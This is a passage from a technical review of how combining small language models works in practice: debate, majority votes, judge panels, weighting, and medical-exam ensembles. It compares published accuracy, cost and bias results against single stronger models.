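### Debate among the models or a simple vote

Models can also debate without a judge. Each model answers, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and answers again, and the group then takes a majority vote. A fair test compares the result with a majority vote on the first answers, which needs no discussion.

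Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, made this comparison with nearly the same models as in MArgE: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and an earlier release of Mistral 7B. They used 100 questions from each of three sets and repeated the experiment five times. These are the results for a group with one of each model:

| | Common-sense questions | General-knowledge exam (MMLU) | School mathematics |
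|---|---|---|---|
| Vote before debate | 66.6% | 57.8% | 86.8% |
| Vote after debate | 65.4% | 63.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 74.8% | 82.6% | 93.2% |

Debate made this group more accurate on two of the three sets, but the group still scored below GPT-4o mini on all three. Across all seven mixed groups, debate lowered the vote's accuracy in 15 of 21 cases. Groups that included GPT-4o mini beat that model alone in only 1 of 15 cases after debate. In that case, two copies of GPT-4o mini and one Llama scored 1.4 points higher on the mathematics questions, which is within the margin of error. Wynn and colleagues found that models often gave up correct answers to agree with the others.

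Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested groups of five copies of one small model on seven sets of questions. A single Qwen2.5 7B averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a simple vote 76.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Most of the benefit came from counting several answers.

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each participant counts the others' answers as evidence and adjusts its belief. If every participant starts with a 60% chance of giving the right answer, a round of discussion will make some more confident in that answer and some less, but the average will still be 60%. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Participants in the model count answers without assessing the reasons for them, so good reasons could still help. Choi and colleagues found that average accuracy stayed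 nearly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

However, each of their groups used only one model, and in the groups they call heterogeneous, that model played different roles, such as doctor and programmer. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods with four models on nine sets of questions. None of the methods beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and question set. All five improved when each participant could draw on a different model. But improving on a weak method does not show that a mixed group beats its best member, and Wynn and colleagues' mixed groups rarely did.

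Mixing models may make a group less likely to abandon a correct minority view. Carro and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 and other commercial models into panels of seven and prompted about half of each panel to hold a false belief about the subject. In panels of Claude copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but had no clear effect on the accuracy of the Claude panels. The mixed panels also had varied personas, which may have contributed to the difference, and false beliefs would not be split so evenly among models outside the experiment.

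Weaker models are worse at resisting a wrong majority. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which used logic problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected a wrong consensus 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, compared with 3.6% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models act as judges and debate their verdicts. Its best debate between different models, all versions of Qwen, scored 84.5%, while the strongest participant scored 87.8% alone. A plain vote is therefore the safer default for small open-weight models, and a debate is worth running only if it beats both that vote and its best member alone.

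### Why ART and MArgE give different results

ART and MArgE disagree much less than their main results suggest. The table shows how far each method scored above or below its own judge answering alone.

| | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART, best smaller model, one argument per side | −5.6 | −11.0 | −10.7 |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | −8.7 | −9.9 | −18.0 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini rates the claim | +3.5 | +1.0 | −2.7 |

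In ART, Llama 70B rates and compares the arguments but does not rate the claim. MArgE is similar when the claim starts at 0.5, and like ART, it then falls well short of its judge. It outperforms its judge only when GPT-4o mini also rates the claim, so this rating is the most likely reason that MArgE and ART get different results.

A difference in the judges' ability is a less likely explanation. When each model answered alone, Llama 70B and GPT-4o mini scored within 3.4 points of each other on every set. They could still differ in how well they rate arguments, which these scores do not measure.

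The number of models writing arguments could matter more. MArgE combines up to nine first-layer arguments from three models, while ART uses two or four from one model. ART also requires arguments on both sides, whereas MArgE lets each model argue either side. But these features did not bring MArgE close to its judge's performance when the claim's starting score was 0.5. They may help only in combination with the judge's rating, if at all.

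An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same claims and the same number of arguments throughout. The arguments would come from either one small model or three, and the claim's score would start at either 0.5 or the judge's rating. Running all four combinations with both GPT-4o mini and Llama 70B would show the effect of each difference. The experiment would also need to measure how accurate each judge's ratings are without any arguments.

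A smaller version would reuse the existing ART trees. Llama 70B would rate each of the 500 claims in a set once, and that rating would replace the starting score of 0.5. If the result beat both the rating alone and Llama 70B's ordinary answers, the smaller models' arguments would be adding something the judge lacked.

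## Panels of judges from different families against a single judge

In a panel, each model gives its verdict without exchanging arguments with the others. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that a few small models from different families can judge better than one large model, with less bias and at lower cost. Later studies build on this argument.

### Three small models against GPT-4

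The panel consisted of Cohere's Command R (35 billion parameters), Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The single judge was GPT-4, the usual choice at the time. The panel's models were cheap, but only Command R is open-weight, so a user could not run the whole panel on their own hardware.

The test covered six datasets. Three contain questions that take one search to answer, two contain questions that take several, and the sixth contains 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. On the question sets, the judge saw a question, another model's answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. People did the same job, and Verga and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with them using Cohen's kappa. If *p* is the share of items on which two raters agree and *q* is the share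 expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). For example, if two raters agree on 90% of items and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.8.

| Question set | GPT-4 | Command R | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-3.5 | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.726 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.894 | 0.859 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, one search | 0.830 | 0.815 | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.867 |
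| HotpotQA, several searches | – | 0.886 | 0.849 | 0.827 | 0.871 |
| Bamboogle, several searches | – | 0.885 | 0.898 | 0.846 | 0.896 |

The panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did on all three sets where the table has a figure for GPT-4. On the Chatbot Arena prompts, Verga and colleagues compared each judge's ranking of nine models with the ranking from people's votes. The rank correlation was 0.778 for the panel and 0.667 for GPT-4. Nine models form 36 pairs, so the panel put 32 pairs in the same order as people's votes did, and GPT-4 put 30.

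The panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost seven to eight times as much, at $10 and $30. The panel's advantage depends on current prices, and by late 2025 some small commercial models cost about $0.15 per million input tokens, an eighth of the panel's input price.

GPT-4 trailed the panel most on Natural Questions, and much of that gap came from the prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using too much background knowledge when it only had to match an answer to the reference. They told it not to overthink the task or worry about facts in the outside world, and its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The new prompt lowered the panel's kappa from 0.763 to 0.699, below GPT-4's, mainly because GPT-3.5's dropped to 0.509. When each uses its better prompt, the panel still leads by 0.763 to 0.725.

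This explanation also limits how far the result applies to claim verification. A judge checking a claim from memory has no reference answer, so it needs the background knowledge that interfered with GPT-4's judgments. In Ng and colleagues' experiment, three small models voted on claims without a reference, and GPT-4o mini beat them by 8 to 19 points.

### Whether the panel beat its best member

Verga and colleagues compared their panel mainly with GPT-4, which was not on the panel. Their tables list GPT-4 and each panel member separately and give no average. Kohli, who found that nine judges amounted to about two effective votes, describes the comparison as one with the average judge, which the tables do not support.

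Kohli's underlying point is still right. The panel beat the average of its three members on all five question sets, by 0.017 to 0.027, but it beat the best member on only two, by 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA. It trailed the best member by 0.002 to 0.015 on the other three. With between 316 and 784 human-checked answers per set, gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The panel did better on Chatbot Arena, where its rank correlation was 0.778, compared with 0.730 for the best member.

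Haiku was the best member on three of the question sets and Command R on two. A panel is therefore a reasonable hedge for someone who can't test the judges first. Someone with a few hundred labelled examples could find the best judge and pay for only one model.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared panels with their best members more directly, but it measured consistency instead of accuracy. Judges saw pairs of answers to 650 questions, each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often swapping the order changed the verdict. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easier version and from a single model in the harder one.

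| | Inconsistent pairs, easier | Inconsistent pairs, harder |
|---|---|---|
| Best member of the strong panel (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Strong panel | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best member of the weak panel (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Weak panel | 11.6% | 40.0% |

Both panels were slightly more consistent than their best members. The weak panel gained more, but still contradicted itself about 1.6 times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. Among 13 single models, the more consistent ones tended to make fewer errors on labelled data (rank correlation 0.89), but this may not hold for panels, because pooling verdicts can reduce random variation without correcting mistakes the members share.

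### Learning how far to trust each judge

*SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to weight judges without knowing the correct answers. The method estimates how often each judge accepts true answers and how often it rejects false ones. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true answers and 40% of false ones. A verdict of "true" from this judge doubles the odds that an answer is true, and a verdict of "false" cuts them to a third.

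The method multiplies these factors across all the judges, starting from odds supplied by GPT-2, a tiny language model from 2019 that learns to predict the judges' verdicts from the question and answer. Like Dawid-Skene estimation, the method counts a mistake that several judges share as several pieces of evidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their judges sometimes made correlated errors.

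The tests used open-weight models as judges, with eight to ten small ones of 7 or 8 billion parameters and five larger ones, mostly of about 70 billion. The judges decided whether replies in a dialogue contained made-up information (HaluEval), whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were truthful, and which of two Chatbot Arena answers people had preferred.

| | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | Chatbot Arena |
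|---|---|---|---|
| Best small judge | 76.6% | 69.8% | 64.7% |
| Small judges, majority vote | 76.2% | 67.5% | 63.9% |
| Small judges, SkillAggregation | 81.1% | 68.8% | 64.4% |
| Best larger judge | 80.2% | 83.9% | 70.8% |
| Larger judges, majority vote | 80.8% | 83.6% | 70.6% |
| Larger judges, SkillAggregation | 84.8% | 84.6% | 70.7% |

On TruthfulQA, the small panel still scored a point below its best member even with learned weights, and the larger judges all beat it, by 10.6 to 15.1 points. This was partly because of one very weak judge, an early Mistral model that scored 55.1%, less than the 56.1% it would have scored by calling every answer untruthful. Without that model, the panel scored 70.4%, slightly above its best member, but a user would need some labelled answers to know which judge to drop.

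HaluEval is the exception. There, the small panel beat the best of the larger judges by 0.8 points, but most of that gain came from GPT-2, not the panel. When Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 to imitate the small judges' majority vote, it scored 78.8%, 2.6 points higher than the vote itself. This can happen when the vote's errors are partly random, since a model that learns the general pattern from thousands of examples will not reproduce them all. GPT-2 might also improve on a single large judge if trained to imitate it. Without that comparison, the result doesn't show that small panels are better than large judges.

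The method also needs a large batch of similar items. With only 1,000 examples from TruthfulQA or Chatbot Arena, it did not reliably beat a plain vote.

### Small models that review one another

The largest reported gain for small models on TruthfulQA comes from *EdgeJury* (Kumar, 2026). Four instances drawn from three models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each answer the question in a different role, such as looking for exceptions or explaining step by step. Each instance then scores the anonymous answers and lists specific faults. An 8-billion-parameter Llama, the "chairman", writes the final answer after reading all the answers and reviews. A last step labels each statement in the final answer by how far the four original answers agree with it, but does not change the answer.

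| Method | Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one answer | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, most common of three answers | 66.4% |
| Majority vote of three different models | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, most common of five answers | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved passages | 72.1% |
| EdgeJury without the chairman's synthesis | 67.4% |
| EdgeJury without the reviews | 68.6% |
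| EdgeJury | 76.2% |

On these figures, the gain depends on both the reviews and the synthesis, since removing either brings the system back to about the level of a simple vote. But Kumar compared EdgeJury with a single 8-billion-parameter model and tested no stronger judge. EdgeJury used about 3,900 tokens per question, nearly eight times the single model's 500, so a user might do better to run one larger model instead. The questions were also multiple-choice, and their answer lists contain clues to the right option, so the 76.2% can't be compared with scores on TruthfulClaim.

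Some of Kumar's other figures are hard to reconcile with the headline accuracy of 76.2%. The reported accuracy is 88.7% on the 85.4% of questions where every statement was labelled "consistent". Correct answers to those questions would account for 75.7 of the 76.2 percentage points. EdgeJury would then have got only about 3% of the remaining questions right, far fewer than by guessing.

The significance test raises a similar problem. EdgeJury's lead of 13.4 points on 817 questions and the reported test statistic of 24.7 together imply that EdgeJury and the single Llama were both wrong on only about ten questions. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 72. The overlap should be even larger than that, because the same Llama model wrote two of EdgeJury's four drafts and its final answer. Kumar has released the code, but the result should carry little weight until someone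 else reproduces it.

### Sending each claim to the models that suit it

If models have different strengths, a system could choose judges to suit each claim instead of polling all of them on every claim. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SciTrue* on claims from scientific papers. The judge is given a claim with a table or figure and must decide whether the evidence supports it. Most claims appear twice, once with the original evidence and once with a subtly altered copy, and a system gets credit only if it judges both correctly.

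| Method | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, the best single model at first | 69.9% |
| Three best models, combined | 72.2% |
| The same, with routing by type of evidence | 73.0% |
| All eight models, combined | 66.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 alone, tested later | 74.4% |

Four ways of combining the three models' verdicts all gave 72.2%: a majority vote, weighting by confidence, weighting by reliability and a search over every subset of models. Adding five weaker models lowered the score by 6 points, so the choice of models mattered far more than how their verdicts were combined.

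Routing was the only change that improved on 72.2%. Almost every model read tables better than figures, but by different margins, so the models ranked differently on the two. GLM-4.6V-Flash, a small open-weight model, was a middling judge overall but competitive on figures, so Bao and colleagues used it only for figures. The improvement was 0.8 points, or about three of the 352 pairs, which is too few to show that routing works.

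A single newer model then beat the routed ensemble by 1.4 points. In the final blind test, Claude Fable 5 alone got 98.15% of pairs right and a five-model ensemble got 97.92%, a difference of one pair. These scores are much higher than the earlier ones because the system now used the fact that each pair has one supported and one refuted member, so it only had to choose which version of the evidence fitted the claim better. On the original data, this change raised the three-model system from about 73% to 93.5%, a far larger gain than from any change of model. The method can't be used to check an isolated claim, because there is no pair to compare.

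Commercial models had no automatic advantage here. Gemma 4 31B is open-weight, and alone it beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 2.3 points.

Routing requires different models to be best on different groups of claims, and MArgE provides a small example. Of its three models, Llama was best on TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim, and Phi was best on MedClaim. Sending each dataset to its best model would average 65.5%, compared with 64.5% for the majority vote, and would take one model call per claim instead of three. This estimate is slightly high because it uses the test results to choose the best models.

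### Varied prompts to a single model

A panel needs verdicts that differ in useful ways, and a single model can produce those too. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models judge Olympiad-level proofs that human experts had already graded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct proofs and on flawed ones. With ordinary prompts, average scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

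The smaller models mostly erred by accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated a faulty step and approved it, and sometimes they filled a gap in the proof without identifying it as one. Naik and colleagues therefore looked for prompts that each direct the model to make a specific check. For example, one has the model check whether the proof meets the conditions of every theorem it uses, and another has it compare what the proof shows with what the problem required.

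The final version makes 12 calls to the same model. Five use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use their own specialized prompt. The system accepts a proof only if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are "correct". On one of the three datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The share of proofs on which Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict three times in a row rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

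The gain came from separate verdicts based on different checks, not from repetition alone. Naik and colleagues also ran the best single prompt 12 times and afterwards chose the voting threshold that gave the best result, which favors that method. It was still less accurate and less consistent than the varied prompts on both models they tried. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

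The frontier models were not tested with 12 prompts of their own, so the experiment does not show how far ahead they would be with them. Stronger models also helped to build the ensemble. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote and refined the prompts using 200 graded proofs, and GPT-5 mini marked the errors in the flawed proofs. The ensemble needs this help only once, whereas MArgE needs GPT-4o mini for every claim.

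Factual claims may benefit less than proofs, because a better prompt cannot supply a fact the model never learned. A proof contains most of what a judge needs to find the error, and a better prompt can direct the model to it. StrategyClaim would be the natural place to try the method, because a model may know when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared but fail to combine the two facts. On MedClaim, missing knowledge is probably the larger obstacle.

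*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) examines the same question for writing answers instead of judging them. In a mixture of agents, several models draft an answer and another model merges the drafts. Self-MoA, a variant that takes all the drafts from the best model, usually gave better results than mixing models. Weaker models lower the average quality of the drafts, and the added variety often doesn't make up for it. The five extra models in Bao and colleagues' experiment made the results worse in a similar way.

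Other results suggest that one model can provide much of a panel's benefit. In Kumar's table, a vote among three different models beat three answers from one Llama by only 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. Feng and colleagues had a single judge write its criteria for a question once and then apply them to every pair of answers, which cut inconsistent verdicts by 16.1%, compared with 13% for their best panel. Anyone proposing a panel of three different models should therefore compare it with three calls to the best of them, using varied prompts.

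### Judges that favor their own family

Using judges from different families has one clear advantage when they compare answers written by other models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers that models from the same four families gave to 194 open-ended prompts. Every judge compared every pair in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments, and none judged its own output.

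Awuni and colleagues measured this bias by comparing how different judges scored the same answers. Qwen wrote the best answers overall, so a Qwen judge that preferred them might simply have been right. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and averaged 6.7 across the four.

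Judges may prefer text from their own family partly because it is more familiar. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per word, as text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%, although this does not prove that predictability causes the preference.

A mixed panel can cancel this bias because judges from each family favor their own family's answers. Suppose a Llama answer and a Qwen answer are equally good. The Llama judge gives the Llama answer 57% support, the Qwen judge gives it 43%, and judges from two other families give it 50%. The average is the correct 50%, whereas the Llama judge alone would have favored the Llama answer. This works only if the panel is balanced. When one judge came from the same family as one of the two candidates and no judge came from the other candidate's family, 18.5% of outcomes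 differed from those of the balanced panel.

Verga and colleagues saw the same benefit from using a panel. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among the nine models, while people ranked it fourth. On the two sets of questions that take several searches, they compared the accuracy each judge assigned to the models with the accuracy people assigned. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

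Factual mistakes do not cancel in this way, because a popular misconception biases every family in the same direction. If three judges each have a 70% chance of accepting a particular falsehood, their average acceptance rate is still 70%. A majority vote accepts it 78% of the time, even if the judges err independently.

Awuni and colleagues' judges shared a bias toward the first answer, choosing it 77.8% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders counters this bias, but mixing families does not. Balance did not make their panel accurate either. On 266 comparisons where two human annotators agreed, the panel matched them 57.1% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have matched 42.1%. The annotators often disagreed on the full set, so some of the panel's misses reflect matters of taste.

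A judge's preference for its own model family should matter little when it checks a single claim, because there is no rival answer to favor and because language models reworded both the true and the false claims in TruthfulClaim, StrategyClaim and MedClaim. The preference could matter when a judge chooses between texts by different models. EdgeJury's chairman is a Llama model, and three of the four drafts it reads also come from Llama models, which could lead it to discount a correct answer from Mistral. MArgE avoids the most obvious form of this problem because GPT-4o mini, which scores the arguments from Llama, Mistral and Phi, belongs to none of their families.

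## Votes among models on medical examination questions

Most tests of ensembles on medical knowledge use examination questions, where a model picks one of several answers instead of judging a single claim. The largest recent test, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), ran fourteen models from six providers on 3,076 questions: 1,273 from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance examinations), 500 from PubMedQA and 303 from MedBullets, a set of cases written for American board preparation.

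### Fourteen models, voted in different groups

The study used a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers. All the smaller models are open-weight, but two of the larger ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, are closed. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore added two open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3.5 35B, so that they could test a group of larger models that were all open-weight.

| | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedBullets | All questions |
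|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, best of all (closed) | 94.7% | 83.8% | 81.6% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| Vote of twelve (ten open, two closed) | 93.9% | 83.4% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Vote of six larger (four open, two closed) | 95.1% | 85.3% | 80.8% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, best larger open model | 94.4% | 82.4% | 76.0% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| Vote of six larger, all open | 93.9% | 83.4% | 79.6% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
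| DeepSeek V4 Flash, best smaller model (open) | 94.0% | 81.8% | 77.8% | 88.4% | 86.8% |
| Vote of six smaller, all open | 92.6% | 78.3% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 85.1% |

The vote of twelve models scored 0.3 points below Qwen 3.7 Plus, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .47, 95% interval −1.1 to +0.5 points). Adding the two extra open models left the vote's score at 88.0%.

The six larger models did better. Their vote beat Qwen 3.7 Plus on three of the four sets and by 0.7 points overall, or about 20 questions. On MedBullets it tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, the best single model on that set. Nananukul and Kejriwal report no significance test for the overall lead, which is about as large as the margin of error on the twelve-model comparison. Both closed models were in the group, so the result is evidence about whether open models can add to closed ones, not whether they can replace them.

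The all-open group of larger models is the better test of whether a vote among open models can replace a stronger single model. Its vote scored 0.7 points above its best member and 0.8 points below Qwen 3.7 Plus, the best closed model. A user limited to open models could therefore come close to that score, but not on modest hardware, since DeepSeek V4 Pro alone has 1.6 trillion parameters.

A vote among the six smaller models scored 1.7 points lower than their best member alone, and no subset of the six beat that member either. One of the six, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters, while the other five have between 4 and 21 billion. The best of those five, Qwen 3.5 9B, scored 82.9% alone. Nananukul and Kejriwal do not report whether a vote of the five would beat Qwen 3.5 9B, which is the comparison closest to the trio of Llama, Mistral and Phi. They have released every model's answers,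 so anyone could calculate it.

The best of all possible committees drawn from the twelve models had four members and scored 89.4%, 1.1 points more than Qwen 3.7 Plus. But it was picked after the scores were known, from 495 possible committees of four, so one chosen in advance would probably gain less. *BioEVAL* (2026) found a somewhat larger gain in the same way, on 359 multiple-choice questions in bioengineering. Its best five-model committee scored 92.5% and its best single model 90.0%, a difference of about nine questions.

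The extra accuracy was expensive. The best committee of four cost 3.1 times as much as Qwen 3.7 Plus, and polling all twelve models cost 10.2 times as much. Nearly half of the twelve-model cost came from two medical models that a different company hosted at high prices. Without them, polling the other ten would have cost about 5.5 times as much as Qwen 3.7 Plus. Even the six smaller models together cost $12.91 for the whole test, compared with $5.92 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and $0.84 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. These prices are for hosted models, and a hospital running models on its own machines would have different costs.

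### MedGemma and the missing answer choices

The two expensive medical models were MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, open-weight models that Google trained for medicine. Both did well for their size when the answer choices were visible. MedGemma 27B scored 84.7% overall, more than Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) and Mistral Large 3 (675 billion). MedGemma 4B scored 78.1% and beat three of the five other smaller models, all of which have more parameters than it does.

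Nananukul and Kejriwal then hid the answer choices and asked the same questions again, leaving out PubMedQA because its answers are always yes, no or maybe. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each free-text answer with the correct one. A veterinarian who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49 and rated the other borderline.

Average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two MedGemma models fell furthest, by 37.6 points for the 27B version and 40.0 for the 4B version, while the others lost between 23.9 and 36.8. MedGemma 27B dropped from 86.1% to 48.5%, falling below both large general models it had beaten and slightly below GPT-OSS 20B. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically trained models depend more on the answer choices. On MedBullets, however, Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B lost the most, and MedGemma 4B's loss was exactly average.

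Smaller models generally looked better with answer choices than without them. Without the choices, the average lead of a provider's larger model over its smaller one grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Someone who picks ensemble members by their multiple-choice examination scores may therefore overestimate what small models know.

### Saturation and exposure in training

An ensemble has little room to show an advantage on MedQA because the four leading models already scored between 93.9% and 94.7%. Human experts scored 87.0%, and ten of the fourteen models beat GPT-4's 2023 score of 86.1%. All twelve models in the main comparison correctly answered the same 52% of the questions, so those questions cannot be used to distinguish between methods.

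Models may also score well because they have seen the questions before. To look for signs of this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to write the question they belonged to. Qwen 3.7 Plus produced a question testing the same point 26.8% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 9.3% of the time. Models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points when the answer choices were visible and by 14.5 points when they were not.

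Memorization would produce these results, but so would easy questions with revealing choices. Four further checks favor the second explanation:

- Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 read 120 successful reconstructions and judged 107 of them possible to infer from the choices and textbook knowledge. Neither run found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original question.
- Given the first half of a question, models reproduced the second half no better when told which dataset it came from. Near-verbatim completions were rare, with 10 in 2,160 attempts when the prompt named the dataset and 4 in 2,160 when it did not.
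- Once the analysis compared models only on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were no more likely to answer it correctly.
- Models answered most of their questions correctly without being able to reconstruct them. On the roughly 73% to 91% of questions that a model could not reconstruct, its accuracy stayed close to its overall score.

None of this rules out exposure, because a model can learn an answer without retaining the wording of the question. When a provider's larger model was right and its smaller one wrong, the larger model scored on average 6.5 points lower than usual at reconstructing the question. This is weak evidence against the idea that larger models win by remembering more of the test, because those questions are probably harder, which would also lower reconstruction.

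### Questions that every model missed

All twelve models missed 107 of the 3,076 questions: 48 from MedMCQA, 42 from PubMedQA, 12 from MedQA and 5 from MedBullets. On 94 of them, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. One PubMedQA question asks whether the Barthel index alone is an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The official answer is yes, but all twelve models answered no.

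Some of these answer keys may be faulty. Certain MedMCQA questions have garbled choices, and one refers to a figure missing from the dataset. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys without seeing the models' answers, and told a second reviewer, also a model, to defend the official key. The reviewers rejected 65 of the 107 keys as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another choice, but none of 60 keys from questions that every model had answered correctly. No clinician has checked these verdicts, and a language model may share the mistakes of the models whose answers it indirectly assesses. Removing all 125 questions that the audit flagged, including 60 on which the leading models disagreed, raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed their ranking.

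Qwen 3.7 Plus, the best model, got about 359 questions wrong. On about 252 of those, at least one other model had the right answer, so questions that every model missed account for less than a third of its errors. The models that were right were usually outnumbered, as in Donghwan Kim's groups of three.

Agreement among the twelve was nevertheless a good sign that an answer was right. All twelve were right on 1,448 questions and all twelve were wrong on 107. Even if they chose the same wrong answer on all 107, only 6.9% of their unanimous answers would be wrong. On MedQA the figure is at most 1.8%. Agreement among repeated answers from one small model is much weaker evidence. In *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), Qwen3-8B answered each MedQA question eight times. All eight answers matched on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). The twelve models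 are mostly stronger than Qwen3-8B, so variety among models may explain only part of the difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested unanimous answers by retrieving documents that might contradict them and asking the model again. Wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, depending on the question set, while correct answers changed 3.3% to 5.5% of the time.

### Peer review among small open models

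Two studies are more favorable to ensembles. *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (Zhan, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested five open models: GPT-OSS 20B, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-LLM 7B. Each model answers a question with step-by-step reasoning. Every model then reads all the answers, including its own, and scores each from 0 to 5 for correctness and soundness. The answer with the highest combined score wins, so one model's answer can beat the majority's if the other models score it highly enough.

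They used the MedQA and PubMedQA test questions and 244 questions from HeadQA, a set of Spanish examinations for health professions.

| | HeadQA | MedQA | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B alone | 83.6% | 79.0% | 70.6% | 77.7% |
| Phi-4 alone | 82.0% | 73.1% | 73.6% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 72.1% | 65.8% | 75.4% | 71.1% |
| Majority vote of these three | 84.4% | 78.3% | 73.6% | 78.8% |
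| Peer review among these three | 84.8% | 82.6% | 77.4% | 81.6% |
| Peer review with DeepSeek-LLM 7B added | 85.7% | 82.7% | 77.6% | 82.0% |

The majority vote of these three was the best of the votes, averaging about a point higher than GPT-OSS. But it beat the best single model only on HeadQA, by two questions. It averaged higher than GPT-OSS because GPT-OSS did poorly on PubMedQA, where Llama was the best member. Using the best single model for each set would have averaged 79.3%, slightly more than the vote, and would have meant running one model per question instead of three.

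Peer review is a more convincing success. It beat the best member on all three sets, and on MedQA every group that included GPT-OSS scored higher than GPT-OSS alone. With the same four models, peer review scored 82.7% on MedQA and an ordinary vote scored 75.3%. Excluding each model's score for its own answer hardly changed the best result. The method takes a lot of computation, though, since five models write 5 answers and 25 reviews for each question.

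The study did not include a stronger model, and a single model run differently may already do better. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, GPT-OSS 20B alone scored 85.3% on the same MedQA questions, 2.6 points more than the best peer-review group. Zhan and colleagues limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some of the model's reasoning short, although the two studies also used different prompts. They also did not let GPT-OSS use the same 20 or 30 calls to answer repeatedly and review its own work, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from using different models.

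### Weights for each type of question

*Large Language Model Synergy for Ensemble Learning in Medical Question Answering* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the second favorable study. Its system, LLM-Synergy, combines four older 13-billion-parameter models: Llama 2, Vicuna, and the medically trained MedAlpaca and MedLlama.

One version is a weighted vote. It uses questions with known answers to adjust each model's weight by ½ ln((1 − *E*)/*E*), where *E* is the model's error rate. An error rate of 20% gives an adjustment of 0.69, and an error rate of 40% gives 0.20.

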